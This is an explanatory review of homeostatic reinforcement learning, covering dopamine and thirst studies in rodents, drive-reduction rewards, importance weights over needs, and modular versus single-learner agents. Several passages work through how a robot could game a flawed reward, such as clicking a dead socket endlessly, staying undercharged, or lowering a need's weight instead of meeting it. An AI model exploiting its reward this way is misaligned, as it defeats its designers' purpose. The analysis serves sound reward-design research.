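Dopamine is a chemical messenger in the brain, and neuroscientists widely treat short bursts of it as a signal that drives learning from reward. Augustine measured its release in the nucleus accumbens, a region central to reward, while thirsty mice drank. Water and saline released it equally, although only water quenches thirst for long. Water delivered to the stomach reduced the activity of the neurons that drive thirst but released no dopamine in the nucleus accumbens, and the mice did not learn to press a lever for it. Switching on the neurons that suppress thirst had no effect on dopamine either. The formula predicts these results if the reward follows the sensed effect.

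The brain does register the water's real effect on the body, but later. Grove, Gray and colleagues (2022), in *Dopamine subsystems that track internal states*, gave thirsty mice water for five minutes and recorded individual dopamine neurons. About 22 percent responded to the licking. A second response, in 39 percent of the neurons, began about ten minutes after the mice started drinking, when the bottle was already gone, and its timing matched the dilution of the blood. Salt water strong enough to dehydrate the mice produced only the first response. Water put straight into the stomach also produced the second response.

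Grove and colleagues' results conflict only partly with Augustine's. Both studies found no dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens while water was in the gut, but Grove and colleagues did find it in several other areas, including the dorsal striatum, where Augustine had found none.

Grove and colleagues then tested whether mice learn from the late signal. Mice licked two flavoured solutions in separate sessions. Each lick of one sent an equal volume of water into the stomach, and each lick of the other sent saline. The mice came to prefer the flavour paired with water, even in a test without infusions. In another version, the mice had only ten minutes to drink, and the experimenters silenced their dopamine neurons for the next fifty minutes. These mice did not develop the preference. Real relief therefore trains the estimate. Keramati and Gutkin's theory depends on this training, but they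 assume it in their simulation. It may also explain why mice learn about flavours but not levers from water sent to the stomach, since in normal drinking a flavour always comes before the relief.

The early response also depends on the current need, as the formula requires. Bazzino, Russchen and colleagues (2026), in *Rapidly decreasing phasic dopamine responses precede a hedonic switch*, infused salt solution into the mouths of sodium-deficient rats. In the rats that became sated, the dopamine response dropped sharply just before they lost interest, and only after they had received enough sodium to replace what such rats typically lose. An experiment in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* shows that animals store what a cue predicts separately from how good the predicted outcome is. Rats learned to avoid a lever that signalled a mouthful of water three times as salty as the sea.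 After drugs made them short of sodium for the first time, they approached the lever at once, before tasting the salt again.

Newer work challenges the other half of the theory, that satiation follows the real internal state. In *A learned oral signal drives long-lasting thirst satiation*, Liu, Namkung and colleagues (2026) studied sham drinking, in which water passes through the mouth but the body never absorbs it. Sham drinking suppressed thirst neurons in proportion to the amount drunk, and the effect lasted tens of minutes. The effect weakened with repetition, so the animals must have learned it from earlier drinks that hydrated them. The brain's record of the internal state is therefore partly a prediction too.

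Something similar may happen with food. In *Effects of Saccharin Consumption on Operant Responding for Sugar Reward*, rats that had previously consumed saccharin worked harder for sugar pellets and slowed down less as they ate. This suggests that sweetness had become a weaker sign of incoming calories.

### What a wrong estimate does to the return

The equivalence between maximising reward and staying near the set point assumes that the reward is the real fall in drive. With an estimate, the reward becomes

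reward = real fall in drive + (real drive afterwards − predicted drive afterwards)

If the reward follows an estimate of the need, the agent maximises the error in that estimate along with the real reduction in need. Suppose a robot's drive is the square of the gap between its charge and its set point, and its reward is the estimated drop in drive. Its charge is 5 units too low, and its program credits one unit whenever the plug clicks into a socket. At a dead socket the charge never changes, so every click earns 25 − 16 = 9. With gamma at 0.9 and no drain on the battery, clicking forever returns 90. A working socket that supplies one unit per step earns 9, 7, 5, 3 and 1, for a return of about 22. The robot therefore does better at the dead socket, and better still if it stays low on charge, because a click at a gap of 1 earns only 1. If the reward followed the real drop in drive, the return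 could not exceed the starting drive of 25.

Keramati and Gutkin therefore restrict their equivalence to unbiased estimates of an outcome's effect. With a curved drive, this is not quite enough, because the predicted drive must also be right on average. In the earlier example, the robot had a gap of 5 and chose between two guaranteed units and a coin toss between nothing and four. If the program estimates two units for both options, which is correct on average, both earn a reward of 16. The coin toss no longer earns less, so the robot loses its aversion to risk.

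The dead socket yields so much reward because the formula subtracts a predicted drive from a real one, so the rewards no longer cancel from step to step. A designer can restore the cancellation by keeping one running estimate of the charge and basing the reward on every change in the drive computed from it, including changes that occur when a gauge reading corrects the estimate. Suppose the robot clicks five times at the dead socket, so that its estimate reads full. If a gauge reading ten steps after the first click resets the gap to 5, the robot loses the 25 points it had gained. If it repeats this forever, its return is about 19.6, less than the 22 from the working socket. With a reading after every click, the return from the dead socket falls to about 4.7. The corrections can also retrain the estimate, as the late dopamine signal seems to do in mice, so that the robot eventually stops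 expecting any charge when it clicks into a dead socket.

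## What do importance weights over needs do?

Even a robot with perfect gauges needs some way to compare charge with temperature. So far, the robot in the examples has simply added percentages to degrees, so one degree of excess heat counts for as much as one missing point of charge. An importance weight lets the designer change this. The program works out a drive for each need separately and multiplies each fall in drive by that need's weight:

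reward = weight₁ × (fall in drive 1) + weight₂ × (fall in drive 2) + …

Moerland and colleagues also define the overall drive as a weighted sum of the gaps. The drive from each need can instead be another function of the gap, such as its square.

### Weights as exchange rates

When the robot plugged in, its charge gap shrank by five points and its temperature gap grew by one degree. With both weights at 1, the reward was 5 − 1 = 4. Raising the temperature weight to 5 makes it 5 − 5 = 0. The ratio of the weights therefore sets how much charge the robot must gain to offset each degree of heating. At 5 to 1, the reward is positive only if the robot gains more than five points of charge per degree.

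The robot would still charge with this weight. Waiting also warms it by one degree and uses a point of charge, for a reward of −1 − 5 = −6, so plugging in is better by 6. The difference is 6 at any weight on temperature because both options warm the robot equally, and a need's weight only affects choices between options that differ in that need. Suppose the robot could also sit by a fan, where it cools by two degrees per step and loses a point of charge. The reward there would be 2 × 5 − 1 = 9, compared with 0 at the plug. The robot prefers the fan whenever the weight on temperature is above 2.

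These weights depend on the units. If the program stores charge as a fraction, 0.30 instead of 30, the same weights make a degree worth a hundred times as much charge as before. The weights therefore don't show how important each need is until the needs share a scale. One way to do this is to divide each gap by the largest gap the robot can survive. Charge can fall 80 points below its set point, and if the robot shuts down at 50 degrees, temperature can rise 15 degrees above its set point. The needs are then 30/80 = 0.375 for charge and 3/15 = 0.2 for cooling.

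Even with equal weights, the choice of scale determines how much a degree of temperature counts relative to a point of charge. One degree is a fifteenth of the temperature scale and one point is an eightieth of the charge scale, so a degree counts for about 5.3 points. If the robot could tolerate 65 degrees, a degree would count for only 2.7.

Multiplying all the weights by the same positive factor multiplies every return by that factor, so the best policy stays the best. The overall size of the weights can matter once the designer adds a separate task reward. Suppose the robot earns a task reward of 3 for each step it spends sorting parcels, while its needs grow as they do when it waits. With both weights at 1, a step of sorting earns 3 − 2 = 1 and a step of charging earns 4. With both weights at 0.25, sorting earns 2.5 and charging earns 1. The ratio between the weights is the same in both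 cases, but their overall size now determines how much the robot's needs count relative to its job.

### The drive's shape also acts as a weight

Suppose both needs run from 0 to 1, and the robot has a need of 0.6 for charge and 0.2 for cooling. One action cuts the need for charge by 0.3, and another removes the need for cooling. If each drive equals the need, the first action reduces the drive for charge by 0.3 and the second reduces the drive for cooling by 0.2. If each drive equals the need squared, the reductions are 0.36 − 0.09 = 0.27 and 0.04. The table shows the rewards when charge has a weight of 1.

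| Weight on heat | Linear: charge | Linear: cool | Squared: charge | Squared: cool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.04 |
| 1.5 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.27 | 0.12 |
| 6.75 | 0.30 | 1.35 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| 10 | 0.30 | 2.00 | 0.27 | 0.40 |

With linear drives, the robot switches to cooling when the weight on heat exceeds 1.5 times the weight on charge, but with squared drives the threshold is 6.75 times. This difference is again an effect of deprivation. With squared drives, a small reduction in a need of 0.6 earns three times as much as the same reduction in a need of 0.2, before any weights are applied. Squaring therefore acts like a second weight that changes with the robot's state.

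This second weight lets a robot with fixed importance weights alternate between its needs. With squared drives and a weight of 3 on heat, the robot charges first, because charging earns 0.27 and cooling earns 0.12. Its need for charge is then 0.3, and removing that would earn only 0.09, so it cools next. With linear drives and the same weight, the robot would cool first and return to cooling whenever its need for cooling rose above 0.1, however empty its battery was.

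Deviations above and below a set point can also have different weights. In *Learning Goal-based Movement via Motivational-based Models in Cognitive Mobile Robots*, Berto, Costa and colleagues (2023) simulated a robot with a battery that holds 50 units and a set point of 30. At each step, the robot loses one point of reward for every unit below the set point but only half a point for every unit above it. They chose this ratio because they treated an empty battery as death and too much charge as only discomfort. A trained robot that used one unit of charge per step kept its battery slightly above the set point, where deviations reduce the reward less. One that used only 0.1 units per step, and so was in little danger of running out, stayed at the set point or slightly below.

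In other runs, the robot also received a fixed bonus for pleasure, between 1 and 4 depending on the charging station. These robots ignored pleasure when their survival was at risk. This is unsurprising, since the bonuses differ by at most 3, while the penalty for low charge can reach 30.

### Where the weights come from

In the simplest method, the designer sets the weights by hand. MicroPsi, a cognitive architecture by Joscha Bach, gives its agents bodily, social and cognitive needs, each with its own weight. A designer can make an agent more sociable by raising the weight on its need for company.

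Weights can also adapt while the robot runs. In *An Adaptive Robot Motivational System*, Konidaris and Barto (2006) represent a robot's goals as drives with comparable levels and with priorities that can change over the robot's lifetime. According to Moerland and colleagues, the weight of a need in this system depends on its current level and on a separate priority, which can rise for resources that are hard to get. In *Hedonic Value*, Cos, Cañamero and colleagues (2013) describe the effect as an exaggerated drive for scarce resources and report that it can help the robot adapt.

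A higher weight on a need makes the robot act on it sooner. Suppose drives are squared, the need for cooling stays at 0.2, and the robot can reduce either need by the same small amount. With equal weights, it prefers to charge once its need for charge exceeds 0.2. If chargers are scarce and the weight on charge doubles, it prefers to charge once that need exceeds 0.1, which leaves it more time to find a charger.

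A learner that looks far enough ahead should leave early even without scarcity weights, because its return already counts the time it spends with a low battery. The weights are therefore most useful to robots that look only a few steps ahead, or that move between places faster than they can relearn.

Coninx and colleagues (2008), in *Adaptive motivation in a biomimetic action selection mechanism*, combined adaptive motivation with a model of the basal ganglia, a group of brain structures that help select actions. In a simple survival task, their robot took account of the density of resources and behaved more economically where it could without endangering its survival. Its earlier adaptation also strongly affected its later choices between a plentiful resource and a scarce one. Two robots with the same program and needs can therefore choose differently if they adapted in different places.

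The word "priority" does not always mean an importance weight. *An Anti-Hebbian Learning Rule to Represent Drive Motivations for Reinforcement Learning* (Kompella, Kazerounian and Schmidhuber) has no explicit need levels. Its agent has one drive for each kind of stimulus, such as food or rest, and the squares of the drives always add up to 1. Receiving food lowers the drive for food and raises the others. The reward for food is the amount received, multiplied by the drive for food and divided by a priority between 0 and 1. A higher priority therefore makes each meal less rewarding, but the agent also takes longer to get enough.

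For example, suppose the drive for food is 0.6, the drive for rest is 0.8, and three units of food arrive at each step. With the learning rate that Kompella and colleagues use and a priority of 1, the reward falls from 1.8 on the first step to 1.69 on the second. With a priority of 0.5, it falls much more steeply, from 3.6 to 2.58. Kompella and colleagues gave every stimulus the same priority in their experiments in a simulated hallway and a three-room maze. The agent moved from one source to the next, and in the maze it collected nearly equal amounts of each stimulus. These experiments support the switching mechanism but don't test the effect of unequal priorities.

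### What happens when weights change

A designer who lets weights change has to decide where the weight enters the calculation. It can multiply the reward, or it can be part of the drive, so that the program computes the reward by subtracting one weighted drive from another. The two methods give the same reward when weights are fixed but can give different rewards when weights change, as the table shows for a need of 0.6 whose weight switches between 2 and 1.

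| Event | Reward if the weight multiplies the reward | Reward if the weight is inside the drive |
|---|---|---|
| The robot relieves the need at weight 2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| The weight falls to 1 while the need is 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The need grows back to 0.6 | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| The weight rises to 2 | 0 | −0.6 |
| Whole cycle | 0.6 | 0 |

In the first version, the robot earns a reward of 0.6 per cycle but ends each cycle no better off. It gains like a trader who buys a currency at one rate and sells it at a better one. If relief and regrowth take one step each and gamma is 0.9, repeating the cycle forever gives a return of about 3.5. With a fixed weight of 2, the return could not exceed the starting drive of 1.2.

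Weights that follow scarcity could reward a robot for repeatedly draining and recharging its battery. Suppose the weight on charge is 2 in a building with few chargers and 1 in a building with many. If the trip between the buildings is short enough, the robot gets the most reward by running its battery down where chargers are plentiful and recharging where they are scarce, the opposite of what the designer intended.

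Putting the weight inside the drive makes the rewards cancel again over a whole cycle, so the robot gains no net reward from repeating it. But the robot is now also rewarded when the weight falls. If the need is 0.6 and its weight falls from 2 to 1, the weighted drive falls from 1.2 to 0.6 and the robot receives a reward of 0.6, although its battery is no fuller. This does little harm if the weight is set by a clock, but if the robot's own actions affect the weight, the robot can learn to lower it instead of meeting the need.

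A weight that depends only on the need itself can cause the same problem. To make urgent needs count for more, a designer might multiply each change in a need by its level before the change. Relieving a need of 0.6 in one step then earns a reward of 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. If the need grows back by 0.1 per step, the six steps give penalties of 0, 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, or 0.15 in total, so the agent gains 0.21 per cycle. A squared drive also makes urgent needs count for more, but its reward for relief and its total penalty for regrowth are both 0.36 and cancel out, so it is better to build urgency into the shape of the drive than to add it as a weight.

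*Neural Networks with Motivation* (Shuvaev, Tran and colleagues, 2019) goes further and gives the agent no penalty when a need grows back. The agent has a list of motivations that multiply its rewards, and a motivation can be negative. For a rat on a salt-free diet, the motivation for salt goes from −1 to +1. Drive reduction produces the same switch in the reward for salt without any weight changing sign.

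In one of their tasks, the agent moves around a grid of four rooms that supply water, food, sleep and work. Entering a room earns the current motivation for its resource and resets that motivation to zero. Each motivation grows by 1 per step, up to a ceiling. An agent that stays in one room earns 0.5 per step on average, and one that steps back and forth between two rooms earns 1. An agent that tours all four, spending three steps in each, earns 9 on entering a room it left nine steps earlier, then 0, then 1, for an average of 3.3 per step.

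The tour yields so much reward because the agent gains by staying away, as it does under other rewards that multiply an outcome by deprivation. The ceiling limits this gain, and with a ceiling of 1 the tour yields only 0.67 reward per step. Trained networks learned to tour when the ceiling was high and to alternate between two rooms when it was low.

A ceiling on one motivation works like an importance weight. Shuvaev and colleagues relabelled one room "smoking" and gave it a ceiling of 10, and the other three a ceiling of 1. The network learned to spend five steps in another room, then visit the smoking room, and repeat. They call this a model of addiction, although the resource differs from the others only in how large the desire for it can grow.

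In other training runs, the networks could not observe their motivations. Touring was the best strategy in about three quarters of these runs, but only one network out of 41 learned it. An agent whose weights change therefore has to observe the weights, for the same reason it has to observe its needs.

An agent that chooses its own weights to maximise its reward will neglect whichever needs are hard to meet. Suppose the robot can divide a total weight of 1 between its needs, and over the next hour it can reduce the drive from charge by 0.5 and the drive from heat by 0.1. Equal weights give a reward of 0.3, while putting all the weight on charge gives 0.5. The reward is a weighted average of the two reductions, so no split can give more than the larger reduction. If both needs are growing, the robot will put all the weight on whichever grows more slowly. Konidaris and Barto's priorities instead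 shift towards resources that are hard to get.

A designer therefore has to judge the weights by a measure other than the weighted reward, such as how long the robot survives or how many parcels it sorts. For instance, an evolutionary search could vary the weights and keep the ones that make the robot perform best on that measure.

### Other ways to combine needs

A sum of linear drives can't produce some compromises, whatever the weights. Suppose the robot can settle at the charger, by the fan, or at a spot between them where both work poorly.

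| Where the robot settles | Need for charge | Need for cooling | Sum | Sum of squares | Worst need |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the charger | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.8 |
| By the fan | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.8 |
| In between | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.5 |

The spot in between is the only one that keeps both needs moderate, but no choice of weights makes it the best under a linear sum. If the weights add up to 1, its weighted drive is always 0.5. The weighted drive is 0.8 times the heat weight at the charger and 0.8 times the charge weight at the fan. At least one of the weights is 0.5 or less, so the charger or the fan always has a weighted drive of 0.4 or less.

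Whether a linear sum is adequate depends on what the needs represent. A robot that divides its time equally between the charger and the fan could have average needs of 0.4 and 0.4, which is better than the 0.5 and 0.5 it would have if it stayed between them. The linear sum is adequate if only these averages matter. But if a need of 0.8 does damage even briefly, as overheating might, staying in between is better and the designer has to use a different formula.

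Squaring the gaps is enough here, because the spot in between then has the lowest total. Like Keramati and Gutkin's drive with n = 4 and m = 2, this is concave aggregation, in which each further improvement in a need counts for less than the one before.

Taken to the extreme, this approach makes the drive equal to the worst need. Keramati and Gutkin's formula approaches this limit when n and m are equal and very large. With needs of 0.6 and 0.2, the drive is 0.632 when n and m are 2 and almost exactly 0.6 when they are 10. A robot with such a drive gets almost no reward for cooling down while a low battery is its worst need, even if a fan is right beside it and the charger is far away.

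Many robots use the same idea to choose actions, without learning from a combined drive. *Incorporating Motivation in a Hybrid Robot Architecture* (2004) describes a robot that Arkin and colleagues modelled on the praying mantis. It has variables for fear, hunger and sex drive, and the largest determines which behaviour it may carry out. In *Human-Robot Mutual Learning through Affective-Linguistic Interaction and Differential Outcomes Training* (2024), a robot called Reachy has needs for drink, food and play. At each step, its program finds the need furthest from its set point, and Reachy expresses that need to a human partner with a two-syllable babble.

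The rule of serving the largest need first is simple and never neglects an urgent need for long, but it ignores the time lost in switching. A robot with needs of 0.31 for charge and 0.30 for cooling goes to the charger. After one step there, its need for charge is 0.25 and cooling is now the largest need, so it leaves for the fan. If the trip takes ten steps, the robot spends most of its time travelling. A learner that maximises its return avoids this, because the drive stays high during every trip and lowers the return.

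Strict ordering gives one need complete precedence over the next. The simulated agents in *Improved animal like maintenance of homeostatic goals via flexible latching* follow a fixed list of behaviours, each with a trigger condition. At every step, the program runs the first behaviour on the list whose condition is true. A behaviour can contain a plan of several stages, which stays in control until it finishes or a higher-priority problem interrupts it. This helps the agent avoid leaving a job after a single step.

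The conditions matter as much as the order. Needs keep growing, so the robot is almost never fully charged, and a rule of "charge first, then cool" would keep it at the charger while it overheated. A condition such as "charge below 40 percent" lets the robot cool down once its charge reaches that level. A weighted sum can imitate strict ordering without conditions if one weight is large enough. If needs run from 0 to 1 and change in steps of at least 0.01, weighting charge more than 100 times as heavily as heat makes the smallest gain in charge outweigh complete relief from heat.

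### Weighting what the agent senses

All these methods assume that the robot knows each of its needs equally well. *Interoceptive Attention as Dynamic Homeostatic Prioritization in a Foraging Agent* (Grimbly, Kuske and colleagues, 2026) puts the weights on perception instead. Its agent has noisy internal gauges and can make one more accurate only by making the others less accurate. Instead of a reward, the agent uses active inference, a framework in which an agent forms beliefs about its situation and chooses actions that should lead to the observations it prefers. Here, those observations are gauge readings that indicate a well-supplied body.

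The agent lives on a grid of 36 squares with two food and two water tiles. Neglecting hunger or thirst kills it. A third need, air, runs low on the water tiles but cannot kill it. The agent has a gauge for each need and a fourth gauge that carries no information. Each gauge has six levels and shows the right one with some probability, and the four probabilities can add up to at most 2.6. The uniform agent sets each probability to 65 percent. At every step, the attentive agent sets the probability to 90 percent for the need it believes is most urgent, which leaves about 57 percent for each of the other gauges.

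Over 11 layouts, the attentive agent survived all 60 steps in 41.4 percent of trials and the uniform agent in 19.9 percent. Even a planner that knew the true environment survived only about 66 percent of the time. When Grimbly and colleagues included a twelfth layout they had set aside, the figures were 37.8 and 17.4 percent. Every agent died on the layouts where resources were furthest away.

The benefit came from sharpening the gauge of whichever need was most urgent. An agent that sharpened the gauge of its least urgent need survived less often than the uniform agent. On easy layouts, where hunger dominated, an agent that always sharpened the hunger gauge survived 83 percent of the time, the same as the agent that switched gauges as its needs changed. When food and water took turns as the more pressing need, the switching agent's survival rate was 23.5 percentage points higher.

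The agent uses the accuracy of its gauges twice, once to update its beliefs and once to judge its plans. When Grimbly and colleagues let the planner assume uniform accuracy, the agent lost about half the benefit. In a smaller test on the five easy layouts, they sharpened only the accuracy the planner used, and survival was no lower than when they sharpened both.

The planner may matter so much because it scores a plan by the gauge readings it expects. If a gauge is right with probability p, and each of the five wrong levels is equally likely otherwise, an improvement in the body changes the expected score by (6p − 1)/5 of what it would with a perfect gauge. This factor is 0.88 for the most urgent need, which the agent attends to, and 0.48 for the others, so the planner gives the most urgent need about 1.8 times as much weight as each of the others. Although the agent has no reward to weight,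 its gauge accuracies act as importance weights on its goals.

Grimbly and colleagues have not separated the two effects, but they propose comparing their agent with one that changes how much each need counts without changing the gauges. Their scheme also requires the agent's beliefs about its needs to be roughly right, because an agent that misjudges which need is most urgent will sharpen the wrong gauge.

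## Should an agent learn from one combined reward or one reward per need?

A robot can only drive in one direction at a time, so at some point its program has to settle the conflict between charging and cooling. A *single-learner agent* does this by merging all the needs into one reward per step, which one learner uses to predict the return. A *modular agent* has a separate learner, or module, for each need, each with its own reward, and merges their predictions only when choosing an action.

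### One decision in both designs

Both designs can use *action values*. An action's value is the return that a learner predicts if the robot takes that action now and the best available actions afterwards. With gamma at 0, the return is just the next reward. The table gives these values for the robot's earlier choice between plugging in and sitting by the fan, with both importance weights at 1.

| | Plug in | Sit by the fan |
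|---|---|---|
| Charge module | 5 | −1 |
| Heat module | −1 | 2 |
| Sum of the modules | 4 | 1 |
| Single learner | 4 | 1 |

Both agents plug in. If the designer then raises the weight on heat to 5, the modular agent multiplies the heat module's values by 5. The sums become 0 for plugging in and 9 for the fan, so it goes to the fan at once. The single learner has stored only the totals, 4 and 1, and can't tell how much of each came from heat, so it has to try both actions again under the new reward.

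### Four needs in four corners

*Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues, 2022) compared the two designs in a simulated grid. The agent has four internal variables, representing things like water and blood sugar. Each starts at 0.5, has a set point of 5 and falls by 0.004 per step. Four resources, one for each variable, lie in the corners of a square, and the agent starts in the centre. Each resource is most plentiful in its corner, thins out within a few squares and never runs out. The agent can move up, down, left or right, and it sees only the three-by-three block of squares around it, which at the start contains almost none of any resource. It learns over a single life of 30,000 steps.

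The single learner is a deep Q-network, a neural network that takes in the state and outputs a value for each action. Its input is the resource levels in view and all four internal variables. Its reward is the fall in the joint drive, which is calculated with Keramati and Gutkin's formula, with n = 4 and m = 2. The modular agent has four such networks with the same input, but each is rewarded only for the fall in the drive from one variable. The agent adds the four values for each action and picks the action with the highest total. Each module has 500 units per hidden layer, against 1,024 in the single learner, so both agents have about 1.09 million adjustable parameters. Dulberg and colleagues chose the discount factor that suited the single learner best, 0.5, and used it for the modules too, so the tuning if anything favoured the single learner.

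Learners of this kind usually start with a period of random moves, because otherwise they may settle for the first thing that works. Dulberg and colleagues reduced the share of random moves from 100 percent to 1 percent over periods ranging from 1 step to 10,000. The single learner kept its variables closer to their set points when the period was longer, but the length made hardly any difference to the modular agent. With a period of one step, the modular agent did at least as well as the best single learners.

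Halfway through another set of runs, Dulberg and colleagues fixed one variable at 20, far above any value the networks had encountered. Over 50 runs, the modular agent kept the other three variables steady. The single learner could no longer do so and did not clearly recover. Before this change, it had also overshot its set points and taken longer to stabilise.

The same four researchers tested more kinds of environment in *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023). Modular agents again explored without anything external making them do so, and they coped better than single learners when the environment changed during their lives. They also performed well as the number of needs grew.

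### Why separate rewards help

Exploration is harder when an agent has several needs. Yoshida and colleagues point out that an agent that has found water must keep using it while it looks for food. A single learner that has learned only where the water is depends largely on random moves to find anything else. In a modular agent, the water module's values matter less once the agent has drunk enough. The other modules then determine where it goes, even if they have learned little. The agent ends up in places the water module alone would never have led it to, and every module learns from every step. Dulberg and colleagues hypothesized in 2022 that exploitation by one module therefore serves as exploration for the others, and the analysis in their 2023 study supports this.

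Each module also has less to learn. In standard reinforcement learning, computation grows exponentially with the number of state variables, according to *Modeling sensory-motor decisions in natural behavior*. If each internal variable has ten levels, four of them have 10,000 combinations, while a water module that received only its own variable would face ten. Dulberg's modules receive all four variables, so they don't get this reduction automatically. But the other three don't affect the water module's reward, so its network can learn to give them little weight, whereas the single learner's reward depends on all four.

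Some of the advantage may come from the drive formula instead. With n = 4 and m = 2, the joint drive is not the sum of the separate drives, because an unmet need reduces the reward for satisfying another. A variable fixed at 20 has a gap of 15 from its set point. That gap never changes, so it produces no reward, but it remains under the square root in the joint drive. When the single learner closes a gap of 1 in another need, it earns √(15⁴ + 1) − √(15⁴), or about 0.002, while the module for that need earns 1 for the same change. Unless the program dropped the fixed variable from the formula, the single learner had almost no reward to guide it near its set points.

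Adding needs also shrinks the single learner's reward. When seven other needs have gaps of 2, the single learner gets only 0.05 for closing a gap of 1. A single learner with n = 2 and m = 1 would be a better comparison, because its reward is exactly the sum of the modules' rewards, but the 2022 experiments did not include one. Separate rewards do lose a property that Keramati and Gutkin wanted, because thirst can't make food less rewarding to the food module.

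### When the modules' values don't add up

Adding action values across learners goes back to Russell and Zimdars's *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2003). They found that whether this works depends on what each learner assumes about the agent's later actions.

Dulberg's modules use Q-learning. After each step, a module moves its prediction towards

reward + gamma × the module's own highest value in the next state

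This would be right if the module chose the next action, but the program chooses it using the total of the modules' values. Q-learning is *off-policy*, meaning it learns the value of a policy other than the one the agent follows. Each module's values assume that its own need will always come first. Once training has finished, the total is therefore never too low, and it is too high wherever no single course of action is best for every module.

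*Composing the value signal for dopamine-mediated learning* (Mahajan and Seymour, 2025) shows how this can affect a choice between two paths that lead to different amounts of two juices, each with a weight of 0.5. The left path is really worth 3.5 and the right path 4.5, but the modules' values add up to 5 for both, so an agent that chooses in proportion to these values goes left half the time. These numbers would arise if, for instance, the left path ended in a choice between 7 units of the first juice and 3 of the second, and the right path in a choice between 1 unit of the first and 9 of the second. On the left, the modules predict 7 and 3, and half their sum is 5, even though the agent can get only one of the two juices.

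An agent can also get stuck between its needs. *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes a learner that can serve either of two goals or stay where it is. Suppose a robot with a discount factor (gamma) of 0.9 stands between a charger and a fan, has a need of 10 for each, and can make only one trip.

| | Go to the charger | Go to the fan | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charge module | 10 | 0 | 9 |
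| Heat module | 0 | 10 | 9 |
| Sum | 10 | 10 | 18 |

Each module gives waiting a value of 9, because the robot could still make the right trip one step later. The robot waits, faces the same values again, and waits forever. More training doesn't help, because each module keeps updating from its own best next action. With two equal needs, this happens whenever gamma is above 0.5.

This can happen even if the robot can make more than one trip. If it can use the fan three steps after plugging in, the charger scores 10 + 7.29 = 17.29, which is still less than 18, but if it can use the fan after two steps, the charger scores 18.1 and the robot sets off.

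Movement in Dulberg's grid is of this more forgiving kind because the agent can undo any step with the next one. When two equal rewards are equally far away, a step towards one multiplies its value by 1/gamma and the other's by gamma. The total always rises, but at a gamma of 0.9 it rises by only 0.6 percent, a gain that a small error in a network's predictions could cancel. At Dulberg's gamma of 0.5, it rises by 25 percent. The short horizon may therefore have protected the modular agent from the problems of adding values, and a robot that has to plan long trips would not have that protection.

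### Other ways to train and combine the modules

Russell and Zimdars' remedy is to train the modules with Sarsa, which updates each module using its value for the action the whole agent actually takes next, instead of the module's highest value. All the modules then predict returns for the same policy, so their predictions can be added to give the agent's total return. In the table above, a robot that keeps waiting gets no reward, so both modules' values for waiting fall towards 0 and the robot eventually leaves. Russell and Zimdars showed that Sarsa modules learn the best policy for the whole agent, while Q-learning modules may not.

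However, Sarsa modules lose some of the flexibility that makes the modular design attractive, because the values they learn depend on the agent's current priorities. In Mahajan and Seymour's simulations, an agent that pursued one juice for a while unlearned the value of the other, so it could not switch back quickly when its priorities changed. Modules that observe all the agent's needs could learn different values for different priorities, but each module would then have to handle every combination of needs again.

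Mahajan and Seymour propose soft Q-learning, in which the agent pays a small penalty for departing from a default policy, such as moving at random. The best policy under this penalty always keeps some randomness, and the modules assume the same randomness when they predict the future. The program then combines two action values, v₁ and v₂, as

τ × ln(w₁ × e^(v₁/τ) + w₂ × e^(v₂/τ))

where w₁ and w₂ are the weights and τ sets the strength of the penalty. The result is exactly the value that a single learner would arrive at, provided that its reward combines the needs by the same formula.

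That proviso matters for a robot with needs. Suppose both weights are 0.5, τ is 1, and an action earns 5 for charge and −20 for heat. The weighted sum is −7.5, but the formula gives about 4.3, because the exponential reduces the large loss's contribution to almost nothing. A robot using this formula would keep charging while it overheated. Mahajan and Seymour acknowledge that their formula optimises something other than a weighted sum, and they find that it can fit people's choices poorly when people are trying to maximise a weighted sum. Adding the modules' soft values directly instead gives a policy close to, but not quite, the best one for a weighted sum.

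Mahajan and Seymour tested soft Q-learning in a grid of four rooms with three goals, where the priority goal changed every 1,000 episodes. Soft Q-learning collected more total reward than Sarsa modules and the other methods they tried. Ordinary Q-learning modules performed best only when the experimenters gradually made the agent's choices less random, whereas in Dulberg's grid the length of the random period hardly mattered. But the three goals were places to reach, not internal variables that run down, so the result doesn't show which method keeps a body closest to its set points.

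*Inductive biases of neural network modularity in spatial navigation* also supports modular designs. Agents with modular networks handled unfamiliar navigation tasks better than agents with one undivided network, and the undivided networks still did worse after ten times their original training. The modules did not correspond to needs, though, so the study supports dividing up a network more than dividing up a reward.

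Dulberg and colleagues suggest replacing the plain sum with another learner that adjusts each module's weight over time. Like any agent that chooses its own weights, this learner would need a reward other than the weighted one.

Their grid also leaves out the kind of conflict that the robot faces at the charger. Each resource changes only one variable, and all four variables have the same set point, starting level and rate of decline. The needs compete for the agent's time, but meeting one never directly worsens another. A charger that also heats the robot would be a harder test of the modular design, because the action with the highest value in the charge module would do lasting damage to another module's variable.

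## What do agents trained on their own needs learn to do?

Dulberg's agents move around a small grid, and their bodies are represented by only four numbers. Other researchers have trained simulated animals with legs and a few physical robots on rewards computed from needs, although this work also began on a grid.

### Surviving on nine squares

The survival reward described earlier is the logarithm of the agent's chance of surviving each step. Yoshida (2016), in *On Reward Function for Survival*, tested it on a battery-powered agent in a three-by-three grid. One square held food and another held poison, and the agent did not initially know which was which. At each step it could move one square or eat. The battery lost one percentage point per step and gained five from each bite of food. After each bite, the food moved to a random square.

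Under Yoshida's survival formula, the agent was certain to survive the next step if its battery was at 60 percent and it had not been poisoned. Its chance of survival fell to about 90 percent at a charge of 50 percent and to 41 percent at a charge of 30 percent, and too much charge was as dangerous as too little. Poison halved the chance. The reward was the logarithm of this chance. Without poison, that equals minus the squared gap between the charge and 60, divided by 1,000, so the agent in effect received minus its drive as a reward. A charge of 50 percent gave a reward of −0.1 per step, poison lowered the reward by a further 0.69, and the reward was never above zero.

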